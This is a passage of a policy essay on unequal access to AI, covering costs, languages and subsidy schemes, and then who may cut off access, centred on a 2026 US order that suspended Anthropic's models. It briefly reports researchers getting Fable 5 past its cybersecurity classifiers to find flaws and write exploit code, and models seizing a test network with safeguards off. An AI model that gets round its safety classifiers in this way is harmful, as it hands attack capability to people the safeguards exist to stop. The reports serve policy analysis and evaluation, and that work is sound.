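In the South, the number of AI users equals about 23 percent of the number of people online. If internet access there rose to the North's 90.1 percent and that proportion stayed the same, AI use would rise to about 21 percent. The gap in AI use between North and South would shrink from 12.1 percentage points to 6.4, so the difference in internet access accounts for roughly half of the gap.

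This is probably an overestimate. People who are still offline tend to be poorer and less educated than those already online, and fewer of them would take up AI. The figures also mix years and age groups.

About 73 percent of internet users in the South have basic digital skills, compared with 78 percent in the North, so these skills explain less about who is left out than one might expect. They include finding and judging information online, but someone can have them and still not know what to ask a model or when to distrust its answer. In the 1970s, a person beside the terminal helped users with this kind of problem.

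### Countries and languages

As of late 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered its models in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, which together have about a fifth of the world's population. Most of those people live in China and have strong domestic models, so exclusion leaves them only a few months behind users of the American models.

Iran and Russia are among the 15 economies where Microsoft found the fastest growth in AI use since the first half of 2025, with growth of 31 and 25 percent respectively. People there may be using Chinese or local products, or reaching blocked ones through connections that hide their location. Neither figure is very reliable, since Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that Microsoft's coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

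Language can exclude people even when a provider is willing to serve them. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that, even after adjusting for income and internet access, AI use was lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little text to train models on. Speakers of these languages can also pay more for the same work, because models usually break their text into more tokens and API customers pay by the token.

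The gap has almost closed for some large languages. On a standard test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70 percent in English and 50 percent in Japanese. On a harder version of the test in 2025, GPT-5 scored 85 percent in English and 87 percent in Japanese. Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in Japan to this improvement, although new national policies took effect in the same period. Progress in Japanese is weak evidence about Lao, because Japanese has an enormous amount of text online and a rich market that rewards developers for handling the language well.

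### What a subscription costs

In late 2025, OpenAI offered a free version of ChatGPT, a standard subscription called Plus for $20 a month, and a top subscription called Pro for $200. The table compares these US prices with rough estimates of the median monthly income per person, counting children, at market exchange rates.

| Country | Median monthly income per person, approximate | Free | Plus | Pro |
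|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $2,500 | 0% | 0.8% | 8% |
| Brazil | $250 | 0% | 8% | 80% |
| India | $50 | 0% | 40% | 400% |

An Indian office worker earning $250 a month would spend 8 percent of it on Plus. But even if India's true median income were twice the estimate, Plus would cost the median person a fifth of their income.

Telecommunications officials consider a basic mobile broadband plan affordable if it costs no more than 2 percent of gross national income per person. By that standard, Plus is affordable where average income is at least $12,000 a year, and Pro where it is at least $120,000, well above the American average. Subscribers must also pay for a data plan, which in the least developed countries already costs a median of 6.1 percent of average income.

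ChatGPT's free version mainly limits how much people can use it and their access to its most capable settings. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, free users could send ten messages in five hours before ChatGPT switched them to a smaller model. They got one message a day with the version that reasons at length before answering. Plus subscribers had much higher limits, and Pro subscribers also got a stronger model, GPT-5 Pro. OpenAI often changes these limits, but in 2025 the free ones were enough for a student with a few homework questions and far too low for someone who wanted to write software all day.

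### How universal service works

Telephone regulators faced a similar problem with customers who were poor or expensive to reach. Universal service is the goal of getting a basic service to everyone, usually through subsidy. While AT&T had a monopoly, it could keep household rates low by charging more for long-distance calls. Competition made that difficult, because a company such as MCI could undercut the inflated long-distance price without serving remote farms. Congress therefore told the FCC, in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, to collect and spend the subsidy openly.

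Telecommunications companies pay a percentage of their revenue from interstate and international service into a fund, and usually add the charge to their customers' bills. The fund pays companies that serve expensive rural areas, gives schools, libraries and rural clinics discounts, and takes $9.25 a month off the telephone or internet bill of a low-income household. The percentage is

*t* = *S* / *B*

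where *S* is the amount the fund needs and *B* is the revenue it can charge. A fund that needs $8 billion has to charge 10 percent if companies report $80 billion of such revenue, and 36 percent if they report only $22 billion. The actual rate rose from about 6 percent in 2000 to more than 35 percent in 2025, largely because customers moved from long-distance calls to broadband. Broadband revenue is exempt, since the FCC treats broadband as an information service. The line between telecommunications and information services thus shrank the fund's income just as broadband became the service people most needed help to buy.

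The 1996 Act defines universal service as "an evolving level" of service that the FCC must review periodically. Among other things, the agency considers whether a service is essential to education, health or safety, and whether a substantial majority of households have chosen to buy it. The FCC did not extend its discount for low-income households to broadband until 2016.

### What an AI fund would subsidize

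Suppose a rich country wants to help 20 million people with low incomes, and companies there earn $100 billion a year from paid AI services. It could subsidize a connection at $9.25 a month, or an allowance of 100,000 tokens a day at the $71 a year estimated earlier for a public service. It could also pay for one full-time adviser for every 1,000 people, at $60,000 a year per adviser.

| Subsidy | Cost per person per year | Total per year | Charge on AI revenue |
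|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | $111 | $2.2 billion | 2.2% |
| Allowance of use | $71 | $1.4 billion | 1.4% |
| Help | $60 | $1.2 billion | 1.2% |

A government that paid for all three would need a charge of about 4.8 percent, which would add roughly $1 to a $20 subscription if companies passed it on. Businesses could avoid the charge by running open-weight models on their own computers. If many did so, the rate for everyone else would rise, as it did for telephone customers.

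Each subsidy leaves some barriers in place. France's free Minitel terminals did not help people who found the per-minute charges too high. An allowance of tokens would not help people who are offline, and it would partly pay for basic use that companies already give away. In rich countries, where most people are online and can already use a free chatbot, the money is probably best spent first on helping people use AI. Libraries and adult schools could provide this help and share a few subscriptions to better models among people who need one occasionally. Nobody has much evidence on how many nonusers would benefit, so a government should try this in some towns and compare them with others before paying for advisers everywhere.

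Many people in poor countries need an internet connection before they can use AI, and a national fund would have trouble paying for it. Universal service works in the United States partly because customers in New York can subsidize customers in rural Alaska. Few people in Malawi pay for AI, so a charge on their subscriptions would raise almost nothing. Mobile data for the 1.7 billion people who have a signal but are offline would cost about $60 billion a year, even at $3 a month each, and no international body can tax AI companies to pay for it.

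The basic level would also have to change much faster than it did for telephones. If developers replace their models every six months, a program that took ten years to update its standard would be subsidizing a model 20 generations old. Applied strictly, the majority test would exclude AI in the United States, where only a third of working-age people use it.

A government could instead require the basic model to be no more than, say, 12 months behind the best one on general sale, which would exclude models that developers withhold for safety. That rule is simple, but the fund would have to pay for improvements that most people don't need. A better standard would list everyday tasks, such as explaining a hospital letter or completing a benefits form in the user's own language. An independent body could test models on these tasks every year and add new ones as employers and public offices came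 to expect them. Providers would try to tune their models to the test, so the body would have to keep some tasks secret.

### Will falling prices close the gap?

The main objection is that the market is already solving the problem. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a cheaper ChatGPT plan in India for 399 rupees a month, about $4.50, and in November it began giving new subscribers a year free. Open-weight models have made routine work much cheaper for companies that build products for poorer customers. The median price of a basic mobile broadband plan has also fallen to 1.2 percent of average income worldwide, and small island states and landlocked developing countries met the 2 percent target for the first time in 2026. Twelve of the 15 economies with the fastest growth in AI use are in Asia, including Laos, Vietnam and Cambodia.

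This is good evidence against paying for basic chatbot use, especially in countries where the free versions work well. It is weaker evidence that everyone will soon have access. A free chatbot does not make a data plan cheaper, and three in ten economies still miss the affordability target for both mobile and fixed broadband. The offer in India was a promotion, which a company can end once it has won enough customers or needs the computing power for people who pay more. The share of people using AI has also grown no faster, in proportion, in the South than in the North, which suggests that free versions are not enough to close the gap.

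Top-tier prices, however, have risen. The most expensive individual ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month until December 2024, when OpenAI introduced Pro at $200. The best available model can become more expensive even as a given level of ability gets cheaper, because agents that work for hours use far more computing than a chat does. This matters little to someone who wants a letter explained, but a programmer in Brazil who competes with Americans for work would have to spend 80 percent of the country's median income to use the same tools.

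## Who may restrict or cut off access?

A customer who can afford the best model may still be unable to get it if its developer or a government considers it too dangerous to sell freely. Time-sharing companies in the 1960s had little such reason to turn anyone away. People worried more about what the owner of a central computer could learn about them. That fear led Strassburg to list privacy as an unresolved issue in 1966 and helped defeat the National Data Center.

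To combine the agencies' statistics, the center would have had to match records about the same person. A computer that could do this for research could also have produced a file on any individual. The Privacy Act of 1974 later restricted how agencies share personal records.

Even a common carrier did not have to serve every use, but telephone law gave customers a way to challenge some disconnections. Under the Wire Act of 1961, a telephone company must disconnect a line when a law enforcement agency tells it in writing that someone is using the line for illegal gambling. The company must first give the customer reasonable notice, and the customer can ask a court to restore the line.

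This works for bookmaking because the offense is defined and does limited harm in the days before the line is disconnected. A model that can break into computer networks could do serious harm within hours. Deciding which uses to forbid is also harder, since the same request may help a company repair its software or a criminal attack it.

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released one new model in two versions on June 9, 2026. It put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and blocked dangerous cybersecurity work with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected organizations for defending computer systems.

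Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about both models. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that the company had to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access, and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

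| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | Commerce requires a license, and all customers lose both models |
| June 23 | A customer sues the government |
| June 26 | Commerce lets listed US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the license requirement |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

Most customers went without Fable 5 for more than 18 days, though they could still use Anthropic's older models. Anthropic described Fable as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That is probably how many people could have used it, rather than how many did in its first three days.

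The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws that its classifiers should have stopped it from looking for. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration. If so, the ability that had caused concern was still available in other models after the order removed Fable.

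Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. The company also says that the Commerce Department's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that Fable's safeguards were extremely strong. The government has published no evaluation to compare with Anthropic's. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Lutnick's letter cited possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries. Anthropic, however, says the letter gave no specific details.

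In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". He testified that no other department had reviewed the order and that the law did not require a review (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary export license applications, so an application to sell one product abroad can get more scrutiny than an order withdrawing a product worldwide.

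### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for something it could previously do without one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. It had never sent one that covered every foreign national in the world.

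Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a license when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Both rules cover exports, so Commerce had to treat a customer's access to a model as an export.

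American law counts some transfers inside the country as exports. An engineer who shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague in Texas has exported it to the colleague's home country, provided the colleague learns something about the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's parameters or code. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had itself told companies that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred.

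Commerce could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which Anthropic had accused Chinese laboratories of doing. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs. Experts can sometimes do this, yet showing object code to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export. The comparison understates the problem a little, because distillation has become a routine way to build a model. Even so, a limit on bulk collection would have dealt with distillation without cutting off a student in Toronto who asks ten questions a day.

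No court decided whether Commerce had exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on that ground, but Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that it dropped the case once access returned. The 2018 Act exempts most export control decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies, so the next customer to sue would have to make the same difficult argument. Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce explicit authority over remote access.

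### Who received the restricted models

Anthropic had begun restricting models on its own initiative in April, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. It judged that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and decided not to offer it for general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received the model. In June the company added about 150 more organizations, subject to security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

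Google did something similar on October 28 with Gemini 4 Carbon, which it first gave to selected security teams. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon* that Google would widen access through its Fairwind program, which has more than 650 partners. Applicants fill in a form and go through a background check. Only their internal security teams may use the model, and they must log their use and may not pass their access on.

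| Model | Who chose the first users | Stated criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | Builds or maintains critical software |
| Claude Mythos 5, after June 26 | The Commerce Department, following talks with Anthropic | US organization that operates and defends critical infrastructure |
| GPT-5.6, June 26 | OpenAI, which gave the government the names | "Trusted partners" |
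| Gemini 4 Carbon, October | Google | Governments, critical infrastructure and large technology platforms |

OpenAI started with a small group of users for GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but the government's part in choosing them is unclear. OpenAI said it had told the government about their participation, while Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* calls them "government-approved". In a statement quoted in Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026), OpenAI objected to making the practice permanent because it "keeps the best tools from users" and others who need them.

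Anthropic's list of companies with access included its competitors Google, Microsoft and Amazon, so it was evidently not just favoring its allies. But the list also included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, so smaller security companies without access had to compete with rivals that had a head start.

Starting with large organizations makes sense if the aim is to fix software that everyone uses. One fix to Linux protects millions of machines, and Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. This approach does less for a town whose water system runs on old custom software. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, far more than any invitation list could cover. Since October 6, Anthropic has let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access. This is fairer than making them wait for an invitation,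 although the company still judges the applications.

### Why hold a model back at all?

The best evidence for restriction comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. It reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that both OpenAI models took over its most difficult simulated company network without help in every completed run. The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, released less than six months earlier, never succeeded.

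At that price, 100 attempts cost $16,800. Even if only one in 100 succeeded against a real company, a criminal could make a profit, and someone without the skill to break into a network could pay to have a model do it. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

The institute had also switched off the safeguards, so the result is strong evidence against selling an unprotected version to everyone, but weaker evidence against selling one with good classifiers. Anthropic made this distinction with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. When a classifier blocks a request, Fable passes it to an older model, so the customer loses some ability on that task but keeps the rest of the service.

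Classifiers make mistakes, and dangerous requests are rare, so most of the requests they block are harmless. Suppose customers send a million security-related requests a day and 1,000 are malicious. A classifier that blocks 99 percent of the malicious requests and 5 percent of the others blocks 990 malicious requests and 49,950 legitimate ones. About 98 percent of the requests it blocks are harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier it added after the Amazon report flags more ordinary programming work than before.

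### Who can switch a model off

| Who | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Block some requests, close an account or withdraw the model | Contracts, lost sales and competing models |
| A cloud company | Stop reselling the model, suspend a customer or stop renting computers to the developer | Contracts and the developer's other cloud suppliers |
| The US government | Require an export license, with penalties for disobedience | Statutes, courts and Congress |

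A customer may need all three to cooperate. After Commerce withdrew its order, Anthropic restored its own service within a day but could promise only that Fable would return to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible. Amazon's position was especially awkward because it resells Claude and builds competing models, and its researchers wrote the report that led to the order. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a press report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, and said the decision was not based on a phone call.

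The formal limits on the government had little effect in June. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans sent Commerce 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get its product back. Commerce had not made any conditions for restoring the product public, and it ended the order before any court or committee could test it.

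Negotiation ended the shutdown. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work with its testers, and computing for its research. The company had cooperated on testing for nearly two years and might have offered much of this anyway, but it was in a poor position to refuse while its main product was off the market. When Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, he reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the restrictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

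President Trump had signed an executive order on June 2 that set up a milder process. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and choose those partners jointly with the government. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. The order states that nothing in the section creating this process authorizes mandatory licensing.

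The June 12 letter did not strictly contradict this promise, because Commerce relied on export law and not on the executive order. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from a left-leaning think tank, argues that it did. A developer deciding whether to volunteer may see little difference between the two legal grounds. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the process. Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework it reviewed today*, reported that the White House also decided to share the finished framework only with participating companies.

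### Company discretion, state control or a duty to serve

Developers can act before anyone else knows there is a problem. No law made Anthropic withhold Mythos Preview in April, and a legislature would have struggled to list the model's abilities in advance. A company can also adjust a classifier in days, and a customer it refuses can try a competitor. But a company may restrict access for commercial reasons, as rivals suspected when Anthropic cut off Windsurf. One company's restrictions also achieve little if another company sells the same ability a month later.

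The strongest argument for giving a government control is that it can bind every developer at once. It may also have intelligence about attackers that no company can see. And it can consider the interests of outsiders, such as a hospital that loses its records in an attack but has no contract with the developer and no influence over its decisions. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly. It objects to doing so secretly and without clear authority, because officials could then give one political party early access and deny it to the other.

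People had grounds for that kind of suspicion in June. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, when it designated the company a supply chain risk. Just Security notes that some observers wondered whether the government was singling Anthropic out. No public evidence proves that it was, but Commerce could have answered the question by publishing its evidence and applying the same test to other models. Foreign customers had the most to lose from an arbitrary decision because they could not vote against the officials who made it.

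A duty to serve would make the developer justify any refusal. It would have to sell its ordinary model to anyone who accepted the published terms, unless it could point to an exception in the law. Exceptions might include sanctions, a court order, specific evidence of misuse, and a short list of dangerous abilities reserved for approved users. A programmer in Nairobi or a small competitor who was refused access could then appeal to the law, not just to the company's goodwill.

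New abilities appear before anyone can add them to a list. The law could let a developer withhold a new ability at once if it explains why to a regulator within, say, 30 days. The restriction would end after six months unless the regulator agreed to extend it. Under such a rule, Anthropic could have withheld Mythos Preview, but it would have had more trouble refusing an ordinary customer because of who might buy that customer's company.

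This combination seems better than letting either companies or the state decide alone. Most people usually want abilities that are not dangerous, and the old duty to serve still makes sense for those uses.

### Criteria, notice and appeal

Commerce might not have issued its June order if it had been working from published criteria. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a way to score methods of bypassing safeguards on four measures: how much ability a method adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score very low on the first measure, because cheaper models could already do the same things. Companies should not write the final standard for judging their own products, but a government could adopt the same measures and have its own staff do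 the scoring.

Publishing every test would help attackers, but a regulator could keep the test questions secret and still publish the level of danger that leads to a restriction, who decides, and how to get a restriction reversed.

Notice has to be shorter in an emergency than in a commercial dispute. The government could stop a model immediately if it gave the developer its reasons within two days and the order expired after 14 days unless an independent panel renewed it. Under that rule, the June 12 order would have lapsed on June 26 unless Commerce had persuaded the panel to renew it. The developer could also use the two weeks to build a way to cut off only the customers the order covered. The Center for American Progress proposes court review and a possible congressional override as well. Courts can set limits on future orders, but Congress would rarely act fast enough to help customers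 during a shutdown of a few weeks.

Individuals need a simpler appeal. No panel could hear every case if nearly 50,000 legitimate requests were blocked a day, as in the earlier example. It would be more practical to approve people once. A security professional who had passed a check could use a less restricted model until there was a reason to withdraw approval, much as a nurse can take doses from a locked cabinet without asking permission each time.

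An independent body could do this checking for all developers. It would resemble the professional licensing that Paul Baran suggested for computer workers in 1967, although he wanted to protect private files. Researchers would apply once instead of applying separately to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and no developer could reject a competitor's staff for commercial reasons. If 50,000 people applied and each application took 20 hours to review, the body would need about 600 full-time reviewers for the first year.

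Such a body could also license the models themselves, but the danger of capture would be much greater. It would be safer for the body to start by approving users and reviewing emergency orders. Anthropic has suggested that an independent organization might eventually take over projects like Glasswing, which would be a reasonable place to begin.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

During the June shutdown, a company with its own copy of the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could have used it for the routine security work described in the Amazon report. A public service running open models could offer the same protection to people without suitable computers.

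Many American companies already use Chinese models, mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees called this a security risk. The chairs' examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). The chairs want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

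Running a Chinese model on an American computer does not by itself send data to China. The developer could still have put hidden weaknesses in the model, and testers may not find them. That is a good reason for caution in a power station, but a poor reason to ban a model that sorts restaurant reviews. The chairmen also warn that removing Chinese models later would take years. Open weights protect customers from losing access to a model, but if the chairmen are right, customers would still find it hard to stop using it.

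Banning Chinese models before good American ones exist would make operators of sensitive infrastructure more dependent on a few closed suppliers, and so more exposed to another order like the one in June. Amazon's Ergo is one American alternative, though a weaker one.

Open weights also make restriction much harder, because anyone with a copy can remove the model's safeguards. This matters less while the best open models are some months behind the frontier, because defenders can use that time to fix their systems. If an open model became as good at breaking into networks as GPT-6.2 Astra, nobody could cut off access to it.
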